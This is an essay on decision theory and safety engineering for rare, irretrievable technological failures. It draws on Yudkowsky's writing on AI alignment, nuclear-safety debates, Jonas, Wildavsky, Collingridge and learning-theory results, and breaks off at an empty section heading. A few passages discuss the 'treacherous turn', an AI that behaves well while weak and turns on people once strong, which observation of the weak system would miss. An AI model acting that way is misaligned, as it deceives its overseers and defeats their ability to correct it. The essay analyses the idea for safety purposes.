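# Rational foresight about rare catastrophic failures

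## The question and the terms it needs

Foresight about rare catastrophic failures is the attempt to work out, before anything has gone wrong, how a technology might fail so badly that nobody could correct the mistake. The subject draws on decision theory (the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain), the philosophy of science and safety engineering. Most of what engineers know about danger comes from accidents. When a boiler bursts, investigators find the weak seam, and engineers give the next boiler a thicker one. This method only works if people survive the failure and can build again. When a failure might prevent that, and nobody has ever seen it happen, people have to decide using theory, analogy and calculation, and they disagree about how far to trust these.

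The question has come up over nuclear weapons and reactors, particle accelerators, spacecraft, engineered organisms and AI. In AI, *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties* states it directly. The entry appeared on Arbital, which was a wiki-style site for explanations. Arbital's index, *By Editor*, lists it under Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI. The entry is undated but probably comes from around 2015 to 2017, because Yudkowsky's overview of the field on the same site, *AI alignment* (2015), was last updated in January 2017.

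Much of the writing on value alignment (the problem of building AI systems with the goals their makers intended) consists of reasons to expect that some problem will need solving, or will be harder than people suppose. Yudkowsky asks whether offering such reasons is a good general policy.

Yudkowsky's reason for thinking so starts from a common proposal, discussed in Arbital's companion entry *Context disaster*, to watch whether an AI acts nicely while it is still less clever than its programmers. This uses observations made under one set of conditions to draw a conclusion about another. *Context disaster* compares the problem to drawing from barrels, where draws from one barrel give a statistical guarantee only about later draws from the same barrel. A second barrel may well resemble the first, but somebody has to show that it does. Yudkowsky uses the term "context change problem" for cases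 where good behaviour in the weak system does not go with good outcomes in the strong one.

Yudkowsky argues that inspecting the weak system's reasoning for signs of a plan would not catch some of these problems early, because the system would not yet have formed the intention. Somebody therefore has to foresee them by analysis. He grants that this is hard and that an analyst may miss a problem, but he thinks developers should still try, because those who skip the analysis are left with observation, which will predictably miss whole classes of problem.

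Writers on AI have described many possible "treacherous turns", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. Yudkowsky argues that if even one of them is real, then past some point people must see the danger before it arrives. That seems right, but it doesn't establish which of the many predictions is the real one, or what people would have to give up to act on all of them. Yudkowsky thinks there may be nothing left to offer someone so committed to experiment that they ignore the theory altogether, except a norm: do not predictably destroy the world where it seems that you could have done better. Hardly anyone would reject the norm, but people disagree about what counts as "predictably", which requires some idea of probability, and about whether a better course was really available.

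### An objection to the practice, and the reply

Yudkowsky said he knew of no real arguments against the practice in the literature, so he supplied one. Someone might object that the programme is too pessimistic, or that it will inevitably lose contact with reality and produce only bad ideas, even after critics have refuted them.

His reply is that people really are far too optimistic about the job's difficulty and have said so on record. He left a note in Arbital's entry to find three prestigious examples but never added them. Even with the examples, the reply would not answer the objection, because the optimists could be wrong and the pessimists' predictions could still have no basis. He also suggests that if academics agreed on enough of the obvious difficulties, anyone who called the problem easy would have to explain why the consensus was mistaken, and would lose respect if they couldn't.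 This would usefully discourage careless optimism, provided that the consensus was sound.

An unsigned passage at the foot of the entry, apparently a reader's comment, takes that last point further. Its writer observes that many of the predicted problems have no explicit model. For instance, nobody has described a level of capability at which our poor understanding of self-referential reasoning (a system's reasoning about itself) leads to catastrophe. Such a description would be an argument that the problem may be critical, and would also help clarify what the problem is.

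Yudkowsky had his own partial safeguard against loose prediction. In *Distinguish which advanced-agent properties lead to the foreseeable difficulty*, which he last edited in June 2016, he asks anyone who predicts a dangerous future behaviour to name the kind of advanced ability that would produce it. A prediction in that form is still well short of a model, but critics can ask whether a given system has the ability and whether the ability would have that effect.

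Little in this exchange depends on the technology being AI. The general question is whether it is rational to search in advance for a possible technological failure that nobody has observed and nobody could undo, and to change course based on thin evidence from that search.

### Terms

A *failure mode* is a specific way in which a system can go wrong, such as a valve leaking or a reaction releasing more energy than its designers calculated. People don't assign a probability to a failure mode they haven't thought of. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) reports that the designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954, expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. Nielsen writes that the result shocked them, which suggests that they had not seriously considered a blast of that size.

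Someone can predict that a system will fail without predicting how. In his TED talk (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*), Yudkowsky told the audience that they could worry without believing his exact predictions of disaster. They needed only to expect that things would not go well on the first really critical attempt. A general prediction is easier to defend than a specific one because it doesn't depend on any one story being right. It is also much less useful to an engineer, because it doesn't identify what to redesign. Much of the argument over foresight comes from people defending general predictions while their critics attack specific ones.

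An *irretrievable failure* is one after which no correction and no further attempt is possible. A failure can be irretrievable for one group but not for another. For example, the loss of a space probe can end its team's only try, while humanity as a whole goes on to launch others. Yudkowsky draws this distinction in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). A *critical try* is an attempt whose failure would be irretrievable, whether or not the attempt fails.

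A *clean record* is a run of trials or years in which the failure in question has not occurred. A system may have one because it is safe, because it has been lucky, or because the dangerous conditions have never arisen.

*Expected harm* is the probability of each bad outcome times the harm it does, summed over the outcomes. If outcome *i* has probability *pᵢ* and does harm *hᵢ*, the expected harm is *p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …*. Suppose that over its lifetime a plant has a 20% chance of one accident that kills 10 people and a 1% chance of another that kills 1,000. The expected harm is 0.2 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000, or 12 deaths, and 10 of the 12 come from the rarer accident. The calculation leaves out any outcome that nobody thought of, however bad it would be.

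Finally, a *foresight policy* is the standing practice of searching for failure modes, and acting on the findings, before anyone has observed a failure. Yudkowsky asks his readers to judge a policy of this kind. It can be sound even if many of its predictions are wrong, just as a smoke detector can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. One correct prediction out of a thousand doesn't show that the policy is sound.

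### Possible, probable, and worth acting on

An unprecedented failure raises three questions: whether it can happen at all, how probable it is, and what anyone should do about it. People who argue about such failures often answer one and treat the other two as settled.

People can confuse possibility with probability in either direction. Showing that a disaster is physically possible isn't enough reason to stop a project, because very many disasters are possible and most of them will never happen. Treating an improbable disaster as impossible can also be a serious mistake if the harm is large enough. Even an exact probability isn't enough to decide what to do. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident might easily justify a week of extra checks but not cancellation. The decision also depends on how bad the accident would be, what the checks cost and what the project is for.

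The three questions are fairly easy to separate for air crashes. Nobody doubts that airliners can crash. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so dividing crashes by flights gives a rate, and investigators can usually recover enough of the wreck to identify the failure mode. Regulators can then compare the cost of a new rule with the crashes it would probably prevent. The remaining arguments are mostly about money and acceptable risk.

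If nobody has observed a failure, its probability can't be usefully estimated by dividing the number of failures by the number of relevant trials. The number of trials may be small, disputed or zero. Zero failures divided by a small number of trials is zero, which no sensible engineer would read as proof of safety. Any probability has to come from somewhere else: a theory of how the system works, the record of things thought to resemble it, or somebody's judgement.

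Research can also settle a dispute too late to help decide whether to make a critical attempt. In a 2016 exchange with Yudkowsky about AI, another participant said it was simply an empirical question which problems would turn out to be hard. Yudkowsky (2016) worried that they might have no way to test their disagreement before what he called the "mission-critical stage". Even if simple learning systems showed the faults he feared, the other side could still expect the faults to vanish once the systems predicted better, and Yudkowsky could still answer that the world might end before then.

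### Repeated tries

Some arithmetic shows why it matters so much whether a failure can be undone. If each try has the same probability *p* of failure, independent of the tries before it, the chance of getting through *n* tries without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, that chance is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, for 20 tries. It falls below one half at 69 tries and is about 37% at 100.

These figures are tolerable if the failure is survivable. A team that makes 100 tries should expect about 99 successes and one failure, which it must pay to repair. It will probably do better, because it can study the failure and reduce *p*. If the failure is irretrievable, the first one ends the series. A team that plans 100 tries should then expect only about 63 successes, because a failure will often stop it before it finishes. Planning more tries raises the expected number of successes, but never above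 99. These totals do not include any harm the failure itself does.

A modest risk therefore becomes a near certainty if people take it often enough. But after 20 tries, about four teams in five would still have had no failure.

The calculation assumes that the risk on each try is independent of the others, which may not be true. Sometimes "1%" expresses uncertainty about a fixed fact, such as whether a technology is dangerous at all. For example, there might be a 99% chance that the technology is harmless however often people use it, and a 1% chance that it destroys everything the first time. The chance of surviving 100 tries is then 99%, the same as for one. Two people can therefore agree on 1% but disagree greatly about the danger of a long programme, because one means the risk per try and the other means the chance that the technology is dangerous.

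### A bottle of water

A critical try need not be alarming, as an example from the debate over AI shows. Somebody buys a bottle of water and takes a sip. If the water contained a deadly poison, the drinker could not learn from the mistake, so the sip is a critical try with respect to the assumption that the water is safe. The next sip is also a critical try, and so is the first sip from every later bottle, because the drinker has to avoid being poisoned every time. People don't worry about this because the assumption is extremely unlikely to be false.

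Irretrievability is a reason for alarm only when the probability of failure is more than negligible, or when people don't know what it is. People have excellent grounds for thinking that a bottle of water is very unlikely to poison them, because others have drunk an enormous number of similar bottles, and poisonings are rare and well documented. A sip may be a critical try for the drinker, but humanity has made a great many such tries and learned from the bad ones. A new technology whose failure would affect everyone has no comparable track record. The bottled water example shows that such a technology might be perfectly safe, but it gives no reason to think that it is.

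### Four positions

There are four main positions on what people ought rationally to do about a possible failure that would be irreversible and whose frequency is unknown. Yudkowsky holds that they have a duty to search for failure modes in advance, because observation will come too late for the failures that matter most. Defenders of trial and error answer that people learn what is dangerous mainly by making small mistakes and correcting them, so a society that tries to forecast its disasters will spend heavily on the wrong ones and learn less. On the expected-harm view, an unobserved failure deserves attention in proportion to its probability times its size, so even a very improbable catastrophe can justify a great deal of effort. Advocates of precaution without probabilities hold that when nobody can honestly estimate the probability, the severity of the worst outcome can be reason enough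 to avoid an option.

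## The case for predicting failures before the first attempt

By the early 1970s, long before people commonly argued about this for AI, nuclear engineers were arguing about how to foresee disasters. Power reactors were already running, but the accident people feared most had not happened. The engineers could not responsibly wait for one to learn how likely it was, so they had to decide what they could claim to know without it.

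### Accidents too rare to count

Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, named this difficulty in *Science and trans-science* (1972). He called a question "trans-scientific" if people can state it in the language of science but cannot answer it through science. His examples included the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident and the probability of an earthquake strong enough to destroy the Hoover Dam.

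Suppose one reactor design has a catastrophic accident once in 100,000 years of operation, on average, and another has one once in a million years. A country that ran 100 reactors for 40 years would have about a 96% chance of seeing no accident with the first design and a 99.6% chance with the second, so its engineers probably couldn't tell from the record that the first design is ten times as dangerous. To measure the rates, they would have to run far more reactors and have some of the accidents they wanted to avoid.

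Very low doses of radiation raise a similar difficulty. In *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges*, the German reactor designer Wolf Häfele (1973) examined a calculation by Gofman and Tamplin, two critics of nuclear power. Experiments at doses of about 50 rem (a unit of radiation dose) or more suggested up to 120 extra cancers per million people for each rem. The critics multiplied this by the legal limit of 0.17 rem a year and by 200 million Americans, and got about 4,000 extra cancers. At the 0.005 rem plants kept to in practice, the same calculation gives 120. Häfele objected that the evidence came from doses ten thousand times as large, and that no experiment could check the calculation at such low doses.

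He also applied the critics' method to sulphur dioxide from burning coal and oil, and got about 60,000 American deaths a year. Although this doesn't show that either figure is right, it shows that anyone who acts on hypothetical harms from one technology has to count the hypothetical harms of whatever would replace it.

Harvey Brooks replied to Weinberg in a letter also titled *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). He found the idea useful but thought Weinberg had mixed up questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. The difference matters for foresight because people can sometimes wait for research that would settle a question, but if no research could settle it, they will have to act on reasoning alone however long they wait. Reactor safety involves both kinds of question, because nobody can count catastrophic accidents that haven't happened, but engineers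 can learn a great deal about how often pumps and valves fail.

### Why testing leaves a remainder

Häfele tried to explain why even very good engineering leaves some risk. Newton's laws describe how any apple falls, but to predict the fall of one particular apple, somebody has to measure where it is and how it is moving. Similarly, an engineer may fully understand the physics of a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to slow a reactor down, and still not know everything about a particular rod, such as whether it has a hairline crack. Engineers can add backup systems until the probability of failure is below any given number, but they can't get it to zero. Häfele called the risk that remains the "residual risk".

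Engineers have traditionally dealt with this remainder by trial and error. Häfele thought they could not do so for the worst reactor accidents because the consequences would reach too far. He wrote that every country was too small for that kind of learning and that eventually the globe would be too. His claim now looks too strong for reactors. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl was terrible, but society survived it and engineers modified the remaining reactors of that type afterwards. His reasoning applies only to failures that would prevent a second attempt.

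Häfele's account of testing applies more widely. Reactor engineers test the pressure vessel, the control rods and the pumps separately. To conclude anything about the whole plant, they have to assume they know how the parts will affect one another. They can rely less on that assumption by testing larger and larger units under more realistic conditions. But the more a test depends on the details of one plant on one day, the less engineers can learn from it about other plants. At the extreme, a test shows only that a particular device worked at a particular time and place, and Häfele suggested that such tests might as well be called "happenings".

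He coined the word "hypotheticality" for having to argue about dangers when experience cannot settle the argument, and he expected this problem to spread well beyond reactors. He estimated that supplying the whole world with solar power would need an area about twenty times that of West Germany, and it might shift rainfall in ways that nobody could safely test in advance. Nuclear strategists had the same problem, since they could not learn how to fight a nuclear war by trial and error.

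Häfele did not oppose nuclear power. He thought many of its critics' claims were wrong and even harmful, but he credited the critics with forcing stricter radiation limits and making engineers more alert to danger. He proposed replacing trial and error with formal debate, modeled on the American licensing hearings, where designers had to answer their opponents in several rounds and to a deadline. He said that, in his experience, private consultations with the officials beforehand had not produced the same quality of thought. His proposal is a practical way to do foresight well, and it is better than relying on one gifted pessimist. But the participants in a hearing can agree on a wrong answer, and for the worst accidents there will be no experiment to correct it.

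### Jonas and the stake that nobody may wager

Hans Jonas, a philosopher at the New School for Social Research, turned the engineers' difficulty into a moral rule. In *Technology and Responsibility*, he argued that modern technology had made false an assumption he found in all earlier ethics, that people's actions have only short-range effects and so their responsibility is equally limited. He thought that if people can now affect the distant future, they have a duty to seek knowledge on the same scale as their power.

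People usually can't foresee all the effects of a powerful technology. Hans Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979 in German, 1984 in English) offers a rule for deciding without that knowledge. When a hopeful forecast and a fearful one disagree and the stakes are very high, people should give more weight to the fearful one. Jonas argued that evolution can survive many mistakes because its steps are small, while technology takes large steps quickly. A technology also becomes harder to change as people come to depend on it, so they can change course most easily at the beginning, when they know least.

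Jonas based this on the principle that no one may gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole," as quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*. He accepted that people can't act at all without risking some of what belongs to others, but he objected to staking everything that others have for the sake of an improvement. He considered risking everything to prevent an equally great evil a different matter.

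The rule is much easier to apply when only one option is dangerous. It also needs some standard for which fearful forecasts count, because otherwise anyone could veto any option by imagining a disaster. Jonas limited the rule to threats against humanity as a whole, which helps, but people can easily invent threats of that size too.

### Viking 1 and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that clever precautions do not change what kind of problem people face. His first example is NASA's Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976. Nobody could go and repair it, so the engineers built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive instructions. The engineers tried to guess where the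 antenna was pointing, but they never regained contact.

Yudkowsky compares the radio link to the wings of an aeroplane, which hold it up without making it weightless. The link let the engineers correct many faults from Earth, but the lander was still on Mars, and a fault in the link itself left them unable to fix anything.

Readers questioned the lesson of this story more than its facts. One asked why nobody had caught the error on a replica on Earth, and another answered that the team was short of time because that type of battery does not survive being fully drained. A third pointed out that the mistake was made on Earth, either in the original software or in the update, so greater care could have prevented it. This seems right, so Viking is a poor example of a failure that nobody could have found by testing, though it is a good example of a check worth doing.

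Another of Yudkowsky's examples is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building along its borders in 1929. In his telling, French planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected it to delay an attacker by at least three days and probably a week, long enough to bring up troops. In May 1940 the German army came through faster than that, and France fell without a chance to correct the plan.

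Yudkowsky imagines an official who denies that France has only one try, on the grounds that its soldiers will fight many battles and need not win them all. He calls this a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole has a property because its parts do. A new shoe company can try many designs, but it usually gets only one chance to become a successful business before the money runs out. He thinks critics make the same mistake when they point to the many survivable experiments people can do on weaker AI systems.

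This is logically correct, because many safe tries along the way do not make the last one safe to fail. But most serious critics, including Paul Christiano, claim that the survivable tries can teach people enough to get the critical one right. One reader said that the disagreement is about how much of the learning carries over, and that the essay has no argument that could settle it. Yudkowsky does argue that AI developers face a larger change of conditions than NASA did, which is relevant but doesn't establish how much learning would be enough.

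The Maginot example also drew historical corrections. One reader, citing the military historian Bret Devereaux, said the French built the forts to push any German attack into Belgium, not to win the war by themselves. The French army could then meet the attack there in one decisive battle and avoid another four years in the trenches. The forts did that job, but the army lost the battle. The same reader added that France had misjudged what Germany wanted and so had underestimated how bad a defeat would be. Somebody replied that French war games had shown the danger in the Ardennes, and that the high command had argued it away, which was enough to lose the war. Another reader put more weight on German technical skill, citing the capture of the fort at Eben-Emael by glider troops, although that fort was part of Belgium's defences, not the Maginot Line.

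The corrected example still supports foresight, because the French had a specific prediction of the attack and could have acted on it by putting more troops behind the forest, which would have been a small burden compared with losing the country. But the expensive forts were also a product of foresight, and they didn't save France from the attack.

Anyone who uses the story should also address the point that Germany's attack was a critical try too, and it succeeded. In a war, both sides may get only one try, and each only has to make fewer serious mistakes than the other. A failure isn't probable just because it would be permanent.

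### The argument in steps

Put together, these writers' reasons make an argument of roughly this form:

1. A technology may fail in a way that nobody could correct afterwards.
2. The failure would not show itself under earlier conditions that people can survive.
3. So people can catch it only by reasoning about it before the attempt.
4. Searching for such failures, and acting on the findings, costs less than the loss that people should otherwise expect.
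5. So people ought to search, and to act on what they find.

Step 1 is an empirical claim about a particular technology, and it depends on timing as well as on how bad the failure is. One of Yudkowsky's readers gave the example of an asteroid. If a mission to deflect it fails and there is time to send another, the first mission was not a critical try. But if people build a shield close to Earth that they can test only when the asteroid arrives, they will have one try, however many years they spend building it. Another reader made the general point using control theory, the study of how to keep a system on course, saying that people lose control when things go wrong faster than they can correct them. France misjudged both how fast the Germans would advance and how fast it could respond.

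Step 2 is also empirical, and it is the most disputed step. It can be partly true, because a technology might give early warning of nine failure modes but not of a tenth. NASA lost its Mars Observer probe in 1993, probably to a slow fuel leak that tests on Earth had not reproduced, though those tests presumably caught other faults.

Step 3 more or less follows from the first two, as long as "reasoning" covers more than naming the exact failure. A containment building can hold in radioactive material from an accident its designers never thought of, and people can also refuse to make the attempt. People can take either precaution without predicting the specific failure, but they must judge in advance that something might go badly wrong.

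Step 4 is partly empirical and partly a judgement about value, and as it stands it has a gap. Comparing the cost of a search with the expected loss assumes that the search will prevent the loss. Let *p* be the probability that the technology has the fatal failure mode and *L* the size of the loss. Let *q* be the probability that a search would find the failure mode, if it exists, and that people would then prevent the failure. Let *C* be the full cost of searching and acting, including the cost of any false alarms, which are predicted failures that people act on and that later turn out not to have been dangers. The policy is worth its cost if

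*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a project has a 1% chance of an accident costing £10 billion, so the expected loss is £100 million. A £20 million programme of searching and redesign is worth the money only if, when the danger is real, it has more than a 20% chance of preventing the accident.

The cost *C* can also grow once people start looking for possible failures. Weinberg warned of an "escalation of contingency" in a talk that The Scientist's *Scientists and Education* quotes. He said that public discussion makes an unlikely accident seem more plausible than the specialists intended, and that American reactors had safety system upon safety system as a result. He still praised the openness of the American debate.

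Step 5 needs a moral premise, because what people ought to do doesn't follow from probabilities and losses alone. A modest one, which almost everyone accepts, would be that people shouldn't expose others to a large expected loss that they could prevent by giving up less. Jonas goes further and would forbid some gambles even when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss.

### What "predictably" has to mean

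Yudkowsky's norm against predictably destroying the world can't guide anyone until "predictably" is defined. If it means "with certainty", the norm will almost never apply, because people are hardly ever certain about a new technology. But if one person's prediction of disaster is enough, the norm will apply to nearly everything. Hindsight doesn't show which failures were predictable, since many look obvious once investigators have explained them.

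We can call a failure predictable if people could have used the evidence and methods available before the attempt to give it a probability too high for the benefits to justify. The methods must also be better than guesswork, so they must sometimes give the answer "safe", and that answer must usually be right. A method that rates every new machine unsafe will predict every disaster but give no reason to stop one machine rather than another.

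By this standard, the attack through the Ardennes was probably predictable, because the war games had shown it. The Viking error was too, if a routine check would have revealed that the new software would overwrite the old. The Mars Observer leak may not have been predictable, even though the engineers were careful and understood the physics. The duty is therefore to search competently, since nobody could find every failure.

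It is still hard to tell which methods of prediction are better, because people can check them only against failures that someone survived to record. They then have to assume that the methods work equally well on failures nobody would survive.

### Learning where some mistakes are permanent

Computer scientists have proved mathematical versions of step 3. They study agents, which here means programs that repeatedly choose an action, receive a reward and learn which actions bring more reward. A trap is a state that an agent can enter but never leave. Many results about learning rely on the assumption that there are no traps, which lets the agent try everything and recover from its mistakes.

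A small example shows what goes wrong without that assumption. An agent has a white button that earns it half a point per press and a black button that it has never pressed. In one possible world, the black button earns a full point per press. In another, the first press puts the agent in a trap where it will never earn anything again. The agent can't tell which world it is in until it presses the black button. Any learning algorithm guaranteed to eventually do as well as possible in the good world must therefore press the black button at some point, and it will do the same in the bad world. An agent that never presses the button avoids the trap, but in the good world it earns half a point less than it could on every turn.

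Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter proved a much more general result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021). An agent is asymptotically optimal if its prospects approach, over time, the best still available from its current situation. The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the agent is asymptotically optimal in every environment in a very wide class, roughly all those a computer could simulate using random numbers. The second is that the real environment never lets the agent get arbitrarily close to the highest conceivable reward, so there is always some possible world in which an untried action would lead to something better.

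Under these assumptions, the agent will with probability 1 eventually be either destroyed or incapacitated, where "incapacitated" means roughly that it can no longer destroy itself even if it tries. Being stuck in a trap does not break the guarantee, because a trapped agent has no better option left. Cohen and his colleagues proposed an alternative agent that explores by letting a mentor choose its actions, and does this more often when it expects to learn more. They could prove only that it eventually performs about as well as the mentor or better, which is a much weaker guarantee.

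In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025), Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell studied how much help such an agent would need. In their model, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to keep the product of these chances high. It may ask a mentor what to do, but only a limited number of times. They proved that in general any agent must either keep asking for help in a fixed share of rounds, however long it runs, or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

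They also found that the agent can do better under two conditions. It must be able to apply the mentor's advice to similar situations without much extra danger, and the mentor's choices must follow a pattern that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. Under these conditions, there is a method that shrinks both the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help and the gap between its safety and the mentor's towards zero over time.

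Suppose a plant operator sees a reading between 0 and 100 and must turn a valve left or right. A wrong turn destroys the plant, and a supervisor knows the correct one. If the correct turn follows no pattern, each guess has a 50% chance of disaster, and an operator who guesses ten times has about one chance in a thousand of avoiding it. Now suppose the operator knows that "left" is correct below some reading and "right" is correct above it, but not that the dividing line is at 50. He never has to guess if he asks the supervisor whenever a reading falls between the highest known "left" and the lowest known "right", and he doesn't need to ask otherwise. If the readings are spread evenly and arrive at random, he will ask on average about 14 questions in the first 1,000 rounds and only four or five more in the next 9,000.

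These results are good evidence that trial and error alone can't be safe where there are traps. Some knowledge has to come from a mentor, a theory, or a good reason to think that one situation resembles another. The results do not show that people have such knowledge about any particular technology. The operator is safe because the supervisor already knows the right answer, and nobody can know that from experience when the failure has never happened.

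### A need for foresight is not evidence that it works

The obvious objection to the argument is that people can badly need an ability and still not have it. Steps 1 to 3 could all be true of a technology whose failures nobody can predict. In that case *q* would be close to zero, and even a very large loss might not justify an expensive search.

Weak foresight can justify a duty to look for possible failures before it justifies a duty to stop the project, partly because searching is often much cheaper than acting on what people find. In the earlier example, with an expected loss of £100 million, a small team costing £200,000 would be worth paying for if it had only a 0.2% chance of leading to a cheap fix that prevented the accident. If the project is worth £500 million, that expected loss isn't enough to justify cancelling it on a simple comparison of expected costs. But if the team finds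 good evidence that the chance of an accident is 10%, the expected loss rises to £1 billion and cancelling becomes the better choice.

Yudkowsky instead argues that the most important skill of a good engineer is knowing which projects to refuse. A nuclear engineer asked for a reactor that uses plain water as its only neutron absorber would refuse, because water also slows neutrons, operators cannot add or remove it as fast as they can drop in a control rod, and it turns to steam as the reactor heats up. Yudkowsky also imagines asking an aerospace engineer for a contagious virus that would stop people ageing. The engineer would refuse without needing to predict how a particular attempt would go wrong, because nobody has a good enough theory of what a finished virus would look like.

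The virus is the more useful case because the refusal there rests on ignorance. But ignorance alone can't justify refusing. Yudkowsky notes that metallurgists used to work from recipes without understanding the crystal structure of their alloys. That was reasonable because a bad alloy usually just broke a tool, and they could try again. His case for refusing is strong only when people both lack a good theory and couldn't recover from a mistake.

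Refusing can be a gamble too. One of his readers argued that a worldwide ban on advanced AI would also have to work the first time, because if it failed, less careful developers might take the lead. Whether or not that is true of AI, Jonas's rule gives no clear answer when both courses might put everything at stake.

Jonas also wanted to be "a Cassandra in reverse", in the words of the introduction to Jonas's *The Heuristics of Fear*. He hoped people would believe his prophecies and act on them, so that the disasters never came. That would be the best possible result, but it would be hard to distinguish from a false alarm, since in both cases people take precautions and nothing happens. If a prophet can credit his warnings for every year without a disaster, his forecasts are very hard to refute. Better evidence about whether foresight works comes from warnings that people ignored and from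 predictions about failures that people survived.

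## The case for learning by trial and error

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. The accident seemed to refute an article in which Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, had argued that taking no risks is the highest risk of all. Within days he wrote a letter, *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), denying that it did. He objected to a rule he called "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything new without a guarantee against mistakes. Nobody can honestly give that guarantee, so the rule would forbid everything new.

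Wildavsky thought the rule would also make people less safe. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because people find the faults in the earlier ones. With fewer trials, people find fewer faults, and the rest stay in the machine.

Suppose an old machine kills 100 people a year. A new one would kill 150 in its first year, while engineers find its faults, and 50 a year after that. Over ten years, the old machine would kill 1,000 people and the new one 600, so a rule against harmful trials would result in 400 more deaths. But the benefit of the trial depends on the first year's errors being small. If there were also a 1% chance that the first trial would kill 100,000 people, that risk would add 1,000 expected deaths, more than the 400 lives saved.

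A ban can also lead people to use something worse. The website Contemporary Thinkers gives Wildavsky's example of very slightly toxic chemicals and drugs with long records of use. If regulators ban them, manufacturers may turn to substitutes that people know much less about.

### Anticipation and resilience

Wildavsky developed the letter into a general theory in *Searching for Safety* (1988). *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, quotes his two main definitions. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, usually under central control. An example is forbidding a drug until its maker has proved it safe. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear, and to learn from them. A drug industry that can respond quickly to a new disease is one form of it.

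Wildavsky thought modern societies spent too much on trying to anticipate dangers. People can imagine far more dangers than will ever occur, and they can't tell beforehand which ones will. Acting on each wrong prediction uses up money and attention that they could have kept for the danger that does arrive. This is a serious objection to any foresight policy with a long list of predicted failures, because the false alarms may use up more money and attention than the one correct warning saves.

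He also argued that richer societies are safer because they have resources to spare when something goes wrong. An earthquake in Los Angeles in 1971 killed few people, while a slightly weaker one in Managua the next year killed thousands. This comparison supports his argument less than it seems to, because Los Angeles had building codes, which are a form of anticipation that a rich city can afford.

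In a review also titled *Searching for Safety*, Katzman (1988) accepted that wealth had generally made people safer but doubted that more of it always would. Utah, for example, was poorer than Nevada but had a much higher life expectancy. Katzman thought anticipation worked well for familiar technologies whose accidents were not catastrophic. For unfamiliar ones, where prediction is difficult, he thought a general ability to respond to accidents might be a better use of money. This advice is sensible but helps little with a technology that is both unfamiliar and capable of irretrievable failure, because prediction is difficult and a response may be impossible.

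Wildavsky's most useful argument for such cases is that guarding against every conceivable risk concentrates production in a few large organisations. In his letter, he wrote that it raises costs so much that small producers can't compete. The large organisations that remain tend to respond to trouble slowly and all in the same way, so an unexpected failure is more likely to be catastrophic. He wanted society to have many sources of energy, and said he would limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the industry. Variety can make even an unpredicted mistake survivable, as long as the mistake stays within one of the varieties.

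He did not want to leave everything to resilience, which he said would overload people's ability to respond. He agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, and the letter proposes guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they occur. A failure that might end everything would presumably be among the most dangerous, so he is closer to Yudkowsky on such failures than his slogans suggest. But deciding which dangers to guard against still requires foresight.

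Wildavsky also objected to people who assess a risk and then add extra caution to be "conservative". A proper assessment already accounts for how bad each outcome would be, so he thought the extra caution only brought in whatever policy the assessor had wanted from the start. His objection holds if the assessor is counting the severity of the outcomes twice, but not if the extra caution allows for mistakes in the assessment itself.

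### Decisions that people can correct

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, reached a similar view through a different argument. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes the problem he set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, change has become expensive and slow. His example was the car, whose effects on air quality and social life nobody could have predicted in 1908. Once people could see those effects, they had built too much around the car to change it easily.

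Jonas noticed much the same thing and concluded that people should give more weight to the fearful forecast. Collingridge trusted neither kind of forecast and advised people to choose options that they could correct later. According to *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996), his test for such an option was that people should find out soon and without much expense if it is wrong, and the damage should be small and easy to undo. Collingridge therefore preferred many small units to a few very large ones. A country that builds twenty small power stations over twenty years can find a design flaw in the first and change the rest, whereas one that builds a single giant station has to live with the flaw or pay to replace everything.

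Croy's main criticism is that keeping a decision correctable costs money, and Collingridge can't say how much to spend. In 1908 nobody could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew there would be a problem to monitor. The mistakes might also turn out to be rare or trivial, and then the money would be wasted. If prediction really is impossible, people have no reason to prefer the correctable option to any other. Croy concluded that people can usually predict to some degree, and that they should make sure at least some of the options they develop are correctable.

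This is a fair criticism, but it matters less when one of the options might fail irretrievably. To apply Collingridge's rule there, people only need to know that they could not undo a mistake, which they can often tell from the plan itself. They don't need a list of failure modes or a probability for each. NASA's engineers could not have listed everything that might go wrong with Viking, but they knew that nobody could go to Mars to repair it. So a believer in trial and error has a reason to avoid critical tries wherever there is a reasonable alternative.

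The choice between acting early in ignorance and acting late at great expense is also harder in some cases than in others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reports that societies have managed risks better where people understood how the harm would occur, even when the technology was new.

### Precautions first, then experience

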